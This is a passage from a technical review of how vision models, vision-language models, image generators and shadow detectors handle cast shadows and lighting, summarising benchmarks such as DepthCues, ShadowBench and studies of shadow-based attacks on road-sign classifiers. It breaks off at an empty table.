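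According to *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), the latest depth models learn from tens of millions of images. No known study has repeated the shadow experiment on these models, such as Depth Anything V2. Broader training may have made them less dependent on the dark band, as it perhaps did for DPT, but results from one fridge and one older transformer are weak evidence.

Two recent studies bear on the question but don't answer it. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) creates conflicts between cues and true depth, but varies only objects' size and vertical position. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (2026) tests explanations for the errors of depth models, including Depth Anything V2. It uses a hand-set rule for errors due to poor lighting because there are no labelled examples to learn one from.

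### Matching objects with their shadows

In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) tested 20 pretrained models on six cues that people use to judge depth, including the connection between objects and their shadows. For this cue, they marked an object and a shadow in a photograph and asked whether the two belonged together. The test set had 860 such pairs, and guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

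They froze each model, averaged its features over the object and over the shadow, and trained a small two-layer network on the difference between the averages. The table compares the results for eight models with a separate test of depth estimation on indoor photographs. The last column gives the share of pixels for which a linear probe's estimate was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

| Model | Main training | Object and shadow matched | Depth accurate |
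|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | Depth | 84.7% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 84.0% | 87.8% |
| DeiT III | Object labels | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| MiDaS | Depth | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| MAE | Unlabelled images | 75.7% | 56.4% |
| CLIP | Captions | 62.5% | 44.2% |
| ConvNeXt | Object labels | 61.9% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Object labels | 61.3% | 58.7% |

Danier and colleagues themselves scored 95% on a sample drawn from all six tasks, so people are probably still better than the best models. Depth Anything V2 started from DINOv2 and scored less than one point higher, which suggests that it had most of its ability to match shadows before it trained on depth. In the two examples of shadow pairs that all five of the best models got wrong, the object and the shadow overlapped. This may matter for contact shadows, which touch their objects.

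A linear probe performed close to chance on the features of both DINOv2 and Depth Anything V2. This may be partly due to the form of the input. If matching pairs have similar features, the difference between them is small, and a linear classifier is poorly suited to separating small differences from large ones that can point in any direction.

Across the 20 models, better scores on each cue tended to go with better depth estimation, but ConvNeXt estimated depth far better than MAE while doing much worse at matching shadows. A model can therefore support fairly good depth estimates without matching shadows well, and one that matches them well may not use them to estimate depth. So Danier and colleagues say only that Depth Anything V2 may use these cues.

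In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing whether depth estimates rely on shadows. They broke DINOv2's features down into 32,000 recurring patterns and ranked them by how much each contributed to a linear probe's depth estimates. They then altered the images, for instance with a blur meant to suppress shadows, and measured how the activity of the most important patterns changed. One group of patterns depended on shadows and soft changes in light, another on perspective lines, and a third on abrupt changes in fine detail.

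Shadows therefore probably contribute to depth estimates based on DINOv2. But the blur may also have removed other detail, and the shadow group includes gradual shading as well as cast shadows. Fel and colleagues measured the activity of the patterns, so their results don't show how much an estimated distance would change if the dark band under a car disappeared. Testing this on Depth Anything V2 would require edited road pictures like those van Dijk and de Croon made for MonoDepth.

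## Vision-language models and the direction of cast shadows

Van Dijk and de Croon had to infer how MonoDepth handled shadows from the distances it estimated. Vision-language models accept questions in words, so researchers can ask them directly which way a shadow falls. Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models this way in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, using a benchmark they call ShadowBench. The best model, Google's Gemini-3.1-pro, was nearly as good as people at telling whether a visible shadow fell to the left or the right, but it did far worse when it had to work out where a missing shadow should fall.

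Judging a shadow's direction is different from being invariant to lighting. A model can name a mug correctly whichever way its shadow falls by ignoring the shadow. If the model were completely invariant, its features would hold no trace of the shadow's direction, and it could not answer questions about it. Accurate naming under varied light is therefore no evidence that a model can tell where the light comes from. A failure to locate the light also doesn't mean that lighting has no effect on a model's answers, since Liu and colleagues changed many answers by relighting photographs.

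### One scene with three versions of a shadow

ShadowBench starts from pairs of real photographs, one of a scene without an object and one with the object added. Within the outline of the object's shadow, software measures how much darker each point became. If a patch of floor had a brightness of 100 without the object and 40 with it, the shadow there has an opacity of 0.6. The software can then redraw the shadow on the empty scene by multiplying the brightness at that point by 0.4. Each scene yields three pictures with the same background:

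- the object with its own shadow
- the object without a shadow
- the object and its shadow, mirrored left to right as a unit

The only way to find the mistake in the mirrored picture is to compare the object and its shadow with their surroundings. The new shadow is as dark and soft as the original, and it still agrees with the shading on the object, which was mirrored too. Everything in the background that indicates the lighting, such as other shadows or the sky, is unchanged.

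The match is not perfect, because mirroring also reverses any writing on the object and can move the object to another part of the picture. Annotators corrected the object's position only where it would otherwise float or cut into something. A shadow that bent at a kerb keeps the bend on flat ground, and one that lands on an existing shadow darkens the ground twice. Such faults could let someone identify the wrong picture without considering the light. They may have raised the scores of people and of the better models, but they can't explain low scores.

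Compositing could also make shadows harder to see, so Morita and colleagues had 19 open models read shadow directions in both the original photographs and the composites. The models averaged 60.1% on the photographs and 61.2% on the composites, so compositing did not make the shadows harder for them to read.

The collection began with 2,715 scenes. An automatic filter removed those where something besides the object had changed between the two photographs. Three annotators then rejected scenes with poor outlines or unusable photographs, which left 458. The annotators also marked the point at the object's base where each shadow starts. The correct direction runs from that point to the centre of the shadow.

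### Reading, inferring and judging

In the first task, the model identifies the direction of a visible shadow, choosing from two, three or five directions. In the second, it is given the picture without the shadow and predicts whether the shadow would fall to the left, to the right or down in the picture (towards the camera). In the third, it judges whether a shadow fits the scene, either by answering yes or no about one picture or by picking the correct picture when the correct and mirrored versions are shown side by side.

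Scores are balanced accuracies, meaning accuracy averaged over the possible correct answers. With three possible directions, a model that always answers "right" scores 33.3%, the same as guessing. The human scores come from three master's students, who answered questions on 80 scenes per task.

| Task | Chance | People | Gemini-3.1-pro | GPT-5 | 19 open models, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
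| Visible shadow, two directions | 50% | 97.6% | 92.4% | 88.1% | 74.7% |
| Visible shadow, three directions | 33.3% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 81.7% | 61.2% |
| Visible shadow, five directions | 20% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 52.2% | 35.8% |
| Missing shadow, three directions | 33.3% | 85.7% | 50.8% | 46.4% | 35.6% |
| One picture, yes or no | 50% | 92.6% | 52.4% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| Two pictures, pick the correct one | 50% | 90.9% | 63.0% | 54.1% | 51.4% |

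The last average leaves out one open model, InternVL3-8B, which did not answer in a usable form.

The second and fourth rows give the most informative comparison because their questions offer the same three directions for the same scenes. Removing the shadow lowered Gemini-3.1-pro's score by about 38 points and people's by about 8. The surroundings therefore usually contain enough evidence to find the direction, but the models make little use of it.

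In a small trial, five vision-language models often failed even to read the direction of a visible shadow. They had to give it as an hour on a clock face, and the best model named the right hour 31% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing.

Morita and colleagues queried GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-pro in June 2026. There are no known ShadowBench results for later models, which may do better.

### The same answer for almost every picture

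When the shadow was missing, 14 of the 19 open models gave the same direction for at least 80% of the scenes, usually "right". One of Google's open models, Gemma-4-26B, answered correctly for 93% of the scenes where the shadow should fall to the right, but only 28% of those where it should fall downwards and 10% of those where it should fall to the left, an average of 43.8%. With the shadows visible, it scored 86.6%. Listing the three directions in random order did not change the open models' average, so the bias doesn't come from the layout of the question.

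The models showed similar biases on the yes-or-no task. Most called nearly every shadow consistent, while Gemini-3.1-pro answered "no" 77% of the time. The two-picture version matters because a strong bias can hide some ability. Each pair appears twice with the sides swapped, so a model that always picks the left-hand picture scores exactly 50%. Eleven open models picked the same side at least 90% of the time. Gemini-3.1-pro was correct in both orders for 45.5% of the pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

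However, a habit of favoring one answer does not explain every low score. Gemma-4-31B answered "no" about half the time in the yes-or-no task but still scored only 51.3%.

GPT-5, at 54.1%, and Gemma-4-12B, at 56.0%, are probably slightly better than chance at choosing between two pictures, although Morita and colleagues describe every model except Gemini-3.1-pro as at chance. The standard error, roughly calculated from the published shares, is between one and two points. Neither score is high enough to be useful in practice, and some of the margin above chance may come from faults in the mirrored pictures.

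The models detect whether a shadow is present. When the alternative was the picture without a shadow, the open models chose the correct picture 79.9% of the time on average, and the two best reached 93.3%. A bias toward the more complete picture could explain part of this accuracy, but the result shows that the models can compare two pictures and that their difficulty is with the shadow's direction.

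Mirroring the shading along with the shadow might hide the mistake too well, so Morita and colleagues also rotated the shadow alone. The open models' average rose to 64.0%, but a rotated shadow often has a shape that the object could not cast under any lamp, so a model can reject it without looking at the rest of the scene. They then had an image generator redraw the rotated shadows in more plausible shapes, and annotators kept only the 98 of 1,374 results that had no visible flaws. On these, the average was 52.3%, about the same as with mirroring.

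### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

Larger models were generally better at reading visible shadows, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and two-way accuracy among the open models. The three Gemma-4 models with 4, 12 and 31 billion parameters scored 70%, 87% and 90%. But InternVL3-78B scored only 68%, below the 72% of the 8-billion-parameter version.

Model size helped much less with missing shadows. The three largest open models, with 72 to 78 billion parameters, scored between 32.7% and 37.5%, while Qwen2-VL-7B scored 41.7%. Within the Gemma-4 family, accuracy rose from 34.4% for the smallest model to 42.0% for the 12-billion-parameter model, and stayed at about that level for the larger ones.

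Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, did not help the open models either. It raised their average by 0.4 points for missing shadows and lowered it by 1.0 points for choosing between two pictures. A more specific prompt, which listed evidence to consider such as neighbouring shadows and the sky, had equally little effect. The comparison for reading visible shadows is harder to trust because its starting average for three directions is 50.1%, while the same 19 models average 61.2% in the main results.

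Morita and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the models' lack of knowledge about light, not poor reasoning. The results also allow another explanation. A vision-language model turns the picture into features and passes these to a language model. The features may contain the direction of the light, but the language model may not have learned to use that information. In that case, reasoning in words would not help either.

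### Having an image generator draw the shadow

To supply the missing knowledge, Morita and colleagues combined each open model with FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, an image generator that edits pictures according to written instructions. The process for a missing shadow has three steps.

1. The vision-language model sees the picture without a shadow and writes an instruction to add one. The instruction does not mention a direction.
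2. The image generator draws the shadow.
3. The vision-language model reads the direction of the drawn shadow and gives it as its answer.

Average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 58.9%, and all 19 models improved. Gemma-4-31B went from 42.0% to 79.7%. To choose between two pictures, the vision-language model picked the one that matched the generator's version. This raised average accuracy from 51.4% to 73.5%, although two of the smallest models did not improve.

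The gain could in principle come from splitting the problem into steps. To test this, Morita and colleagues replaced the generator's shadow with one in a random direction for ten of the models. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 30.7%, slightly below chance. With a shadow in the correct direction, it was 67.9%. So the generator must have supplied the direction, and its shadows were nearly as useful as correct ones. Some models did better with the generator's shadow than with the correct one, perhaps because the generator draws shadows that are easier to read.

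People who didn't know the correct directions also checked the drawn shadows. By their judgments, the shadow fell in the correct one of three directions in 85.9% of the scenes, about the same as the students' 85.7% on missing shadows.

Three other image generators also did well when Gemma-4-31B read their shadows, with accuracies of 79.0% for Google's Gemini-3-pro-image, 73.4% for OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and 61.0% for the open model OmniGen2. All these figures remain in some doubt because a sliver of the original shadow could have survived at an object's base if the outline used to cut out the object was slightly too wide. An image generator might extend that sliver without using the rest of the scene.

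Morita and colleagues attribute the generators' advantage to their training. A model trained to produce realistic photographs has to place shadows in them, while a model trained only to produce text about photographs usually doesn't need the shadows' direction. They haven't tested this explanation by training one model both ways.

### How accurately generators light an object

Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) tested generators more precisely in *Shedding Light*. They used photographs of about 1,000 indoor scenes, each lit by a flash from up to 24 directions. Every photograph contains a matte grey ball, whose shading shows where the light came from. They covered the ball with a flat grey disc, asked 16 image generators to paint a ball in its place, and estimated the direction of the light from the painted shading. The error is the angle between the estimated and true directions.

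FLUX.1 Fill, from the same family as the generator in ShadowBench, had the smallest median error, at 11.4 degrees. Most models were below 20 degrees, and the worst, Stable Diffusion 3.5, was at 34.8. The method can be off by up to about 9 degrees on real photographs, so the best generators were close to the limit of what it can measure. But the figures include only balls that passed a quality check, and models that produced fewer acceptable balls tended to have larger errors on those.

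A model could not shade the ball from the correct side just by copying the colours around it. Each picture also had a second ball elsewhere in the scene, where the flash arrived from a slightly different angle. For 12 of the 16 models, the median difference between the light directions painted on the two balls was within about 5 degrees of the real difference. This supports the idea that generators use information from the wider scene.

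However, their accuracy depends heavily on where the light is. The typical error, excluding the three worst models, was about 12 degrees for light from the front or above, 20 to 23 degrees for light from the sides, and 42 degrees for light from above and behind. The generators also tended to move the light towards the front. When a painted ball implied a lamp 30 degrees to one side of the camera, the real lamp was typically about 54 degrees to that side.

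This bias would have little effect on ShadowBench scores. A lamp moved from 54 to 30 degrees on the left is still on the left, so the shadow still falls to the right. The large errors for light from behind matter more, because such light casts the shadow towards the camera, which is the "down" answer in ShadowBench. FLUX.1-Kontext-dev nevertheless did well on a score that gives all three directions equal weight. It was not among the 16 generators that Giroux and colleagues tested, and the scenes were different, so it is unclear whether the two results conflict.

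The benchmark supports the claim that image generators contain usable knowledge of where the light comes from. It gives less support to the explanation that learning to produce realistic images forces them to acquire this knowledge. If that were so, better generators should be more accurate about light, but Giroux and colleagues found no general improvement over four years of models and no relation between accuracy and model size. Stable Diffusion 3.5 did much worse than version 2.0, and the three FLUX.2 models had errors of about 16 degrees, larger than those of the older FLUX.1 Fill.

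Giroux and colleagues suggest that generators learn to make pictures that look right to people, who often miss lighting errors of 30 degrees or more. A generator can therefore satisfy its users with only a rough representation of the light, which is enough to choose between left, right and down, but not to simulate a scene for work that depends on exact lighting.

Giroux and colleagues also scored only the shading on the balls, not cast shadows. A generator could shade an object correctly and still draw its cast shadow in the wrong place. The photographs all show indoor scenes with one main lamp, so the results may not hold outdoors or under several lamps.

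### Shadow information in frozen features

Examining a vision-language model's image features can help show whether the model lacks information about shadows or fails to use it. No ShadowBench experiment examines these features, but Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, tested five frozen models on the related task of matching objects with their shadows. Danier and colleagues later used the same task. Zhan and colleagues made each false pair by matching an object with another object's shadow from the same photograph.

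They trained a linear classifier on the absolute difference between the two regions' average features. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier scores a true pair higher than a false one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Model | Main training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 95.8% |
| Stable Diffusion | Generating images from text | 95.4% |
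| OpenCLIP | Matching images with captions | 94.9% |
| DINO (first version) | Unlabelled images | 92.2% |
| VQGAN | Generating images | 89.0% |

OpenCLIP learned from images and text without generating images, but it scored only half a point below Stable Diffusion. DINOv2, which doesn't generate images either, scored highest. A model can therefore learn the necessary features without learning to generate images, at least for matching visible shadows with objects.

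On photographs from the same collection, Danier and colleagues found a much larger gap between DINOv2 and CLIP, of more than 20 points, with Stable Diffusion in between at 78.5%. They used a smaller CLIP model, a different classifier and a different score from Zhan and colleagues, and any of these could explain the larger gap. Zhan and colleagues' high score with DINOv2 also suggests that Danier and colleagues' linear probe failed on that model because the probe used signed differences. Without the signs, a small difference always counts as evidence for a match, so a low probe score can reflect the probe more than the model.

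A high score is also weak evidence that a model understands light. A shadow usually touches or lies near the object that casts it, so a classifier could often succeed by choosing regions that are close together. Zhan and colleagues compare their models with random guessing, but not with a classifier that receives only the positions of the two regions. The best features in the first DINO came from the second of its 12 layers, which suggests that simple cues account for much of its performance.

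Matching also requires a visible shadow, so it is closer to the reading task that vision-language models already do fairly well. A more revealing experiment would be to train a probe on the image features of a model such as Gemma-4-31B, using ShadowBench scenes with the shadow removed, and test it on new scenes. If the probe found the missing shadow's direction much more often than the model's answers do, the features would contain the information and the language model would be failing to use it. If the probe also stayed near 33.3%, that would support Morita and colleagues' view that the knowledge is missing, though a different probe might still find it.

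## Shadow detectors moved to new places and datasets

A shadow detector labels every pixel in a picture as shadow or not, whereas the models that Morita and colleagues tested had to read or place a single shadow. City planners, for example, use shadow maps made from aerial images to study heat in streets, and the detector they use was often trained on another region. In *ShadowTransfer*, Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri (2026) trained four detectors on images of two American cities and tested them on a third. All four did worse than versions trained on the test city.

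### Scoring a map of shadows

Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, 50 of them in shadow. A detector that never reports a shadow labels 95% of the pixels correctly. Another detector finds 45 of the 50 shadow pixels but also wrongly marks 57 of the others. Its accuracy is lower, at 93.8%, although it is far more useful. The usual score for this task avoids the problem by giving both kinds of pixel equal weight:

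balanced error rate = ½ × (share of shadow pixels missed + share of other pixels marked as shadow)

The detector that never reports a shadow scores 50%, no better than random guessing, while the useful detector scores 8%, the average of 10% and 6%.

When shadows are rare, a detector can have a low balanced error rate and still raise many false alarms. In the example, 57 of the 102 pixels that the useful detector marks are wrong. Mean intersection over union (mIoU), the score used for night street scenes, penalises these false alarms more. The detector scores 42% for shadow and 94% for the background, so its mIoU is 68%.

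### Training in two cities and testing in a third

Mittal and colleagues collected 4,500 aerial images of Chicago, Miami and Phoenix, half at a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel and half at 60. Each time, they trained a detector on 225 images from each of two cities and tested it on 150 images from the third. For comparison, they trained another version on 450 images from the test city, the same total. They scored the detectors by mIoU, ignoring a narrow band around each shadow's border, where annotators can't place the edge exactly.

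Two of the detectors, MAMNet and OGLANet, are convolutional networks designed for shadows in aerial images. A third builds on a small version of DINOv3. CrossEarth, designed for aerial and satellite images, uses a frozen DINOv2. The table gives the results for the sharper images, and its first two columns of scores are averages over the three cities.

| Detector | Trained on the test city | Trained on the other two | Loss in Chicago | Loss in Miami | Loss in Phoenix |
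|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMNet | 79.7 | 73.1 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 9.5 |
| OGLANet | 73.1 | 65.3 | 10.7 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| DINOv3 | 74.7 | 68.4 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| CrossEarth | 78.8 | 75.3 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 2.3 |

All twelve losses are statistically significant, but each comes from a single training run, and the figures for individual cities vary widely between runs. When Mittal and colleagues later trained three copies of each of the first three detectors, DINOv3 lost an average of 3.8 points in Chicago instead of 13.0, and 6.8 in Phoenix instead of 2.6. The average loss across the three detectors changed much less, from 6.9 points to 6.0. The results support a loss of several points, but they don't show which city is hardest to transfer to.

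The loss also appears in S-EO, a collection of satellite images of Omaha, Jacksonville and San Diego. The four detectors scored 2.1 to 8.0 points lower in a city they had not been trained on.

### What might cause the loss

Mittal and colleagues tested several explanations for the loss but do not claim to have found the cause. A shortage of training images accounts for little of it. Increasing the training set from 225 to 900 images reduced the average loss only from 6.5 points to 5.5. Resolution doesn't seem to matter much either. The first three detectors lost an average of 6.9 points on the sharper images and 6.5 on the coarser ones, though none was tested at a resolution it hadn't trained on.

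Errors in the test labels should mostly cancel out, because both versions of a detector are tested on the same labels. However, the annotators drew only the first shadows in Chicago and Miami by hand, with some software help. For later images, including all those of Phoenix, they corrected predictions from MAMNet, OGLANet or DINOv3. If they left some mistakes uncorrected, the Phoenix labels may favour detectors trained on the other cities and make the performance loss there look smaller.

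On S-EO, the loss showed no clear relation to the difference in the sun's height between training and test images, even though a lower sun casts longer shadows. The test covered only three cities, so it could easily have missed an effect.

The cities also differ in their ground and buildings. Buildings cast 53% of the marked shadows in Chicago, while trees cast 47% of those in Miami. Average brightness varies about half as much between images of Phoenix as between images of Miami. Any of these differences could matter, but the three cities differ in all of them at once, so comparing them can't show which does.

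To test whether the overall brightness of the images caused the poor results, Mittal and colleagues adjusted each test image to match the spread of brightness in the training images. Every detector they tried this on did worse in every city than it had without the adjustment. They conclude that the problem lies in the features the networks learned, and that simple corrections such as adjusting contrast cannot solve it.

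The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the adjustment itself can cause errors. It gives an image with hardly any shadow as many dark pixels as an average training image, and these must come from ground not in shadow. In Chicago, it raised MAMNet's false alarms from 0.2 million pixels to 15.4 million, about 70% of all the pixels in the test images. But false alarms fell in four of the nine cases, so this effect can't explain all of the harm.

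Randomly changing colour, brightness, contrast, blur and noise during training worked better. It reduced the average loss from 6.0 points to 4.1, although six of the nine individual changes in loss were within the normal variation between training runs. Differences in appearance may therefore explain part of the loss.

In an unfamiliar city, the detectors mainly assigned lower confidence to real shadows. In Mittal and colleagues' examples, shadows that the locally trained version marks clearly appear only faintly, while the background stays unmarked. Their error measure, averaged over different confidence levels, rose by 0.136 on shadow pixels and only 0.006 on other pixels. But the background is roughly ten times as large as the shadows, so even a small rise there can add many false detections.

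### Remedies tried in the unfamiliar city

Mittal and colleagues tested eight published methods for adapting a network to new conditions, and six of them lost more on average than ordinary training did. The worst, which suppresses features sensitive to changes in colour and blur, lost 14.3 points, compared with 6.7 for ordinary training.

One of the eight, IIM, adds features meant to stay the same when the light changes, much as Lengyel and colleagues' layer did for recognition at night. It reduced DINOv3's average loss from 7.6 points to 6.1 but raised MAMNet's from 4.6 to 9.7. The reason for these mixed results is unclear. Features that don't change with the light may carry little information about shadows, but IIM also passes the original colours to the network, so that information was still available.

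Mittal and colleagues also designed their own addition, SIB, which compresses the smoothly varying part of a network's features, where they expect city-specific information to be. It lost the fewest points on average on the sharper images, 6.4 against 6.9 for ordinary training, but they had used results from the same three cities to design it. On S-EO, it did significantly worse than ordinary training in 7 of 12 comparisons and better in only one.

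Labels from the new city helped far more. Mittal and colleagues retrained half of each detector on about 110 labelled local images. Retraining the encoder, which extracts features, recovered 88% of the lost performance for MAMNet and 86% for OGLANet on the median image. DINOv3 did slightly worse after its encoder was retrained, but retraining its decoder, which turns features into a map, recovered 69%. They used this experiment to locate the problem, but it also suggests that a modest amount of local labelling may help more than any of the general methods.

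They also recommend withholding a detector's least confident predictions. In their test, this reduced errors on shadow pixels in every city, but the result has limited practical use. The test included only pixels known to be in shadow and ranked them by the detector's confidence that they were. It therefore dropped the missed shadow pixels first, and those can't be identified in actual use, where the true labels are unknown.

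### From one collection of photographs to another

For photographs taken from the ground, researchers usually test transfer by training a detector on the 4,089 training pictures in SBU and testing it on the 110 test pictures in UCF. The table gives balanced error rates from *Revisiting Shadow Detection from a Vision-Language Perspective* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the SVL detector. ShadowAdapter is based on Segment Anything, a general model for outlining parts of an image.

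| Detector | SBU | UCF | Shadow missed on UCF | False alarms on UCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSD (2019) | 3.5% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| MTMT (2020) | 3.2% | 7.5% | 10.3% | 4.6% |
| SDCM (2022) | 2.9% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| SwinShadow (2024) | 2.8% | 6.0% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| ShadowAdapter (2025) | 2.8% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| SVL (2026) | 2.4% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

Every detector's error rate more than doubles on the unfamiliar pictures in UCF. Newer detectors make fewer errors on both collections, but the ratio between the two error rates has hardly changed since 2019.

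The doubling may overstate the effect of moving to a new dataset, because UCF could be harder for any detector. Its pictures have cluttered backgrounds and many dark areas that are easy to mistake for shadows. Separating the two effects would require a detector trained on UCF itself, like the locally trained versions in the aerial study.

For their survey *Unveiling Deep Shadows* (2024; revised journal version 2026), Hu, Xing and colleagues retrained many detectors under the same settings. They too found that detectors transfer poorly between datasets, which they attribute to bias in how each dataset's pictures were chosen. They also found inconsistencies in earlier reports and a strong effect of image resolution, so differences of a few tenths of a point between published scores may mean little.

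### Dark surfaces and faint shadows

A surface's brightness depends on both its reflectance and the light falling on it, so sunlit asphalt can look the same as pale concrete in shadow. A detector that has learned to associate darkness with shadow will mark the asphalt as shadow, along with black cars and ponds. Faint shadows can be mistaken for slightly darker paint, and a detector that has learned to ignore such differences will miss them.

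To measure false alarms on dark surfaces, Wang and colleagues picked the 20% of pictures in each collection with the most dark area outside shadows. They scored the detectors on only the darkest 20% of pixels in each picture. The table shows how often detectors trained on SBU mistook dark surfaces for shadow, and what share of the pixels they marked as shadow was correct.

| Detector | SBU, dark surface marked as shadow | SBU, marked pixels correct | UCF, dark surface marked as shadow | UCF, marked pixels correct |
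|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinShadow | 9.6% | 70.1% | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| ShadowAdapter | 8.8% | 72.0% | 28.1% | 29.5% |
| SVL | 7.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% | 47.5% |

On the unfamiliar UCF collection, even SVL was wrong about more than half of the dark pixels it marked as shadow. The UCF figures come from only about 22 pictures, and the share of marked pixels that are correct also depends on how much of the dark area is in shadow. But false alarms on dark surfaces rose for all three detectors, so only part of what they had learned about dark surfaces from SBU carried over.

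People can often settle such cases from the layout of the scene. The annotators of the aerial images counted a dark region as shadow only if it fit the direction of the sun and the shapes around it, and they left out dark water. S-EO's shadow labels are instead computed from a height model of the ground and the sun's position. This avoids confusing shadows with dark surfaces, but the labels can be wrong if the scene changed between the height survey and the photograph.

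Several pictures of the same place can also help distinguish shadows from dark surfaces, because asphalt stays dark when a shadow moves away. In *Consistency as Regularization for Unsupervised Shadow Removal*, Duong, Gomez-Krämer and Carozza (2026) use this to train a network to remove shadows without labelled shadows. In one collection with repeated scenes, an average of 98.8% of shadow pixels were unshadowed in at least one other picture. Comparing pictures would not reveal a shadow that never moves.

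### Adding words to a detector

Wang and colleagues argue that a detector sometimes can't tell shadow from dark material using the picture alone, and that it needs a description of what a shadow is. Their detector, SVL, combines a frozen DINOv3 with CLIP's frozen text encoder, which turns phrases about shadows into a list of numbers. Small trained layers compare these numbers with the features of the whole picture and of each patch. The whole-picture comparison is also trained to predict how much of the picture is in shadow. A final network combines the patch scores with fine detail from an early layer to draw the shadow map.

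The full system had an error rate of 2.4% on SBU and 5.7% on UCF. Without the text and the prediction of shadow area, the rates were 3.7% and 7.8%. Wang and colleagues replaced the phrases to test whether the meaning of the words mattered. The last two columns cover the darkest pixels of the difficult pictures from both datasets.

| Text | UCF error rate | False alarms on dark surfaces | Error rate on the darkest pixels |
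|---|---|---|---|
| About shadows | 5.7% | 7.9% | 7.2% |
| About dark regions | 7.6% | 10.8% | 9.1% |
| About light, but not shadows | 6.3% | 7.7% | 8.4% |
| Irrelevant | 6.4% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| A learned list of numbers | 6.9% | 9.9% | 9.6% |

Text about shadows gave the best overall scores, but irrelevant text produced almost the same rate of false alarms on dark surfaces and about two thirds of the full system's improvement on UCF. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the added layers and training targets, regardless of the text's content. Relevant text did help the detector find shadows. Among the darkest pixels, the detector missed about 6.5% of the shadow with relevant text and 9.0% with irrelevant text.

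This result fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' claim that language mainly reduces false alarms on dark surfaces. Different wordings of the shadow text also changed that false alarm rate, from 6.7% to 9.0%, more than switching to irrelevant text did. On UCF as a whole, SVL's false alarm rate is higher than SwinShadow's.

SVL receives the same text for every picture, so the text provides no evidence about whether a particular patch is asphalt or shaded concrete. It can only help the network make better use of evidence already in the picture.

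### Segment Anything and the outline of a shadow

Segment Anything, a model Meta released in 2023, outlines whatever a user clicks on, including shadows. The annotators of the aerial images clicked on a shadow and then accepted, corrected or rejected the model's outline. They drew many thin and irregular shadows by hand because the model's outlines of them were inadequate. Mittal and colleagues don't report how often the annotators accepted an outline unchanged.

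The outline has no label, so a program that treated every outline as an object would count a well-defined shadow as an object. Someone who wanted only the shadows would still have to pick them out from the other outlines.

For that reason, researchers who use Segment Anything for shadow detection add trained parts to it. The survey by Hu and colleagues lists three such systems from 2023. The later ShadowAdapter generates its own prompts in place of a user's clicks. Its error rates on SBU and UCF are close to those of SwinShadow, which doesn't use Segment Anything, but it mistook dark surfaces for shadows more often than SwinShadow did on UCF. At least in this comparison, a general ability to outline things did not make a detector better at telling shadows from dark surfaces in unfamiliar pictures.

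## Signs, lanes, pedestrians and robots under real lighting

Mistakes about light are more serious when a vehicle or robot acts on them immediately. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) darkened part of each road sign in two test collections, choosing the shadow to make a classifier misread the sign. This worked for 98.23% of the signs from LISA, an American collection, and 90.47% of those from GTSRB, a German one.

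### A chosen shadow on a sign

Without the shadows, the two classifiers correctly identified about 99% of the signs. The simulated shadows left 43% of the sign's original lightness, the average Zhong and colleagues measured in 400 photographs from SBU. Much fainter shadows, which left 70% of the lightness, still misled the classifiers on 73% of the LISA signs and 67% of the GTSRB signs.

These figures count the signs for which a search found a harmful shadow, and that shadow could differ from sign to sign. Like the figures from the searches for misleading lamps, they don't measure how likely the shadow of a passing lorry or a tree is to cause a mistake.

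Zhong and colleagues also cast real shadows on American speed limit signs. Outdoors, they filmed a 25 mph sign with a camera moving towards it. The classifier misclassified the sign in all 220 frames, and classified it as 35 mph in 95.91% of them. In a dark stairwell lit by a torch, it misclassified signs for 25, 30, 35 and 45 mph in 95% to 100% of the frames. They marked the sign's position by hand in each frame of the outdoor film, so that test didn't include finding the sign in the scene.

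Both classifiers were small by current standards. LISA-CNN, the one for American signs, has only three convolutional layers and an output layer (Etim, 2024, *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*). A larger network trained on more varied pictures might be harder to mislead, but the study did not test one. The method also needs a single strong light, because shadows are faint and do less harm under several lamps or a dull sky.

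As a defence, Zhong and colleagues retrained both classifiers with a random shadow on every training picture. Accuracy on unshadowed signs fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. Shadows chosen to mislead the classifiers then succeeded on 59% of signs for the LISA classifier, down from 98%, and on 74% for the GTSRB classifier, down from 90%. The researchers describe this as a significant improvement, and finding a harmful shadow took four to nine times as many attempts, but an attacker could still make both classifiers misread most signs. Training on the most harmful shadow for each picture might protect the classifiers better, but the researchers considered it too slow and did not try it.

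### Shadows that nobody chose

A shadow may have to fall in just the right place to make a sign misread. Zhong and colleagues simulated a shadow moving with the sun across eight German speed limit signs for ten minutes. Each sign was misread for between dozens of seconds and several minutes, and read correctly the rest of the time, even with a shadow still on it.

Results on CURE-TSR are closer to the effects of ordinary shadows. *CURE-TSR* (2017) contains real and computer-generated pictures of signs under various conditions, each at five levels of severity. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained similarly small classifiers on clear pictures and pictures at level 1, then tested them at levels 2 to 5. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers given ordinary training, over five runs.

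| Condition | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
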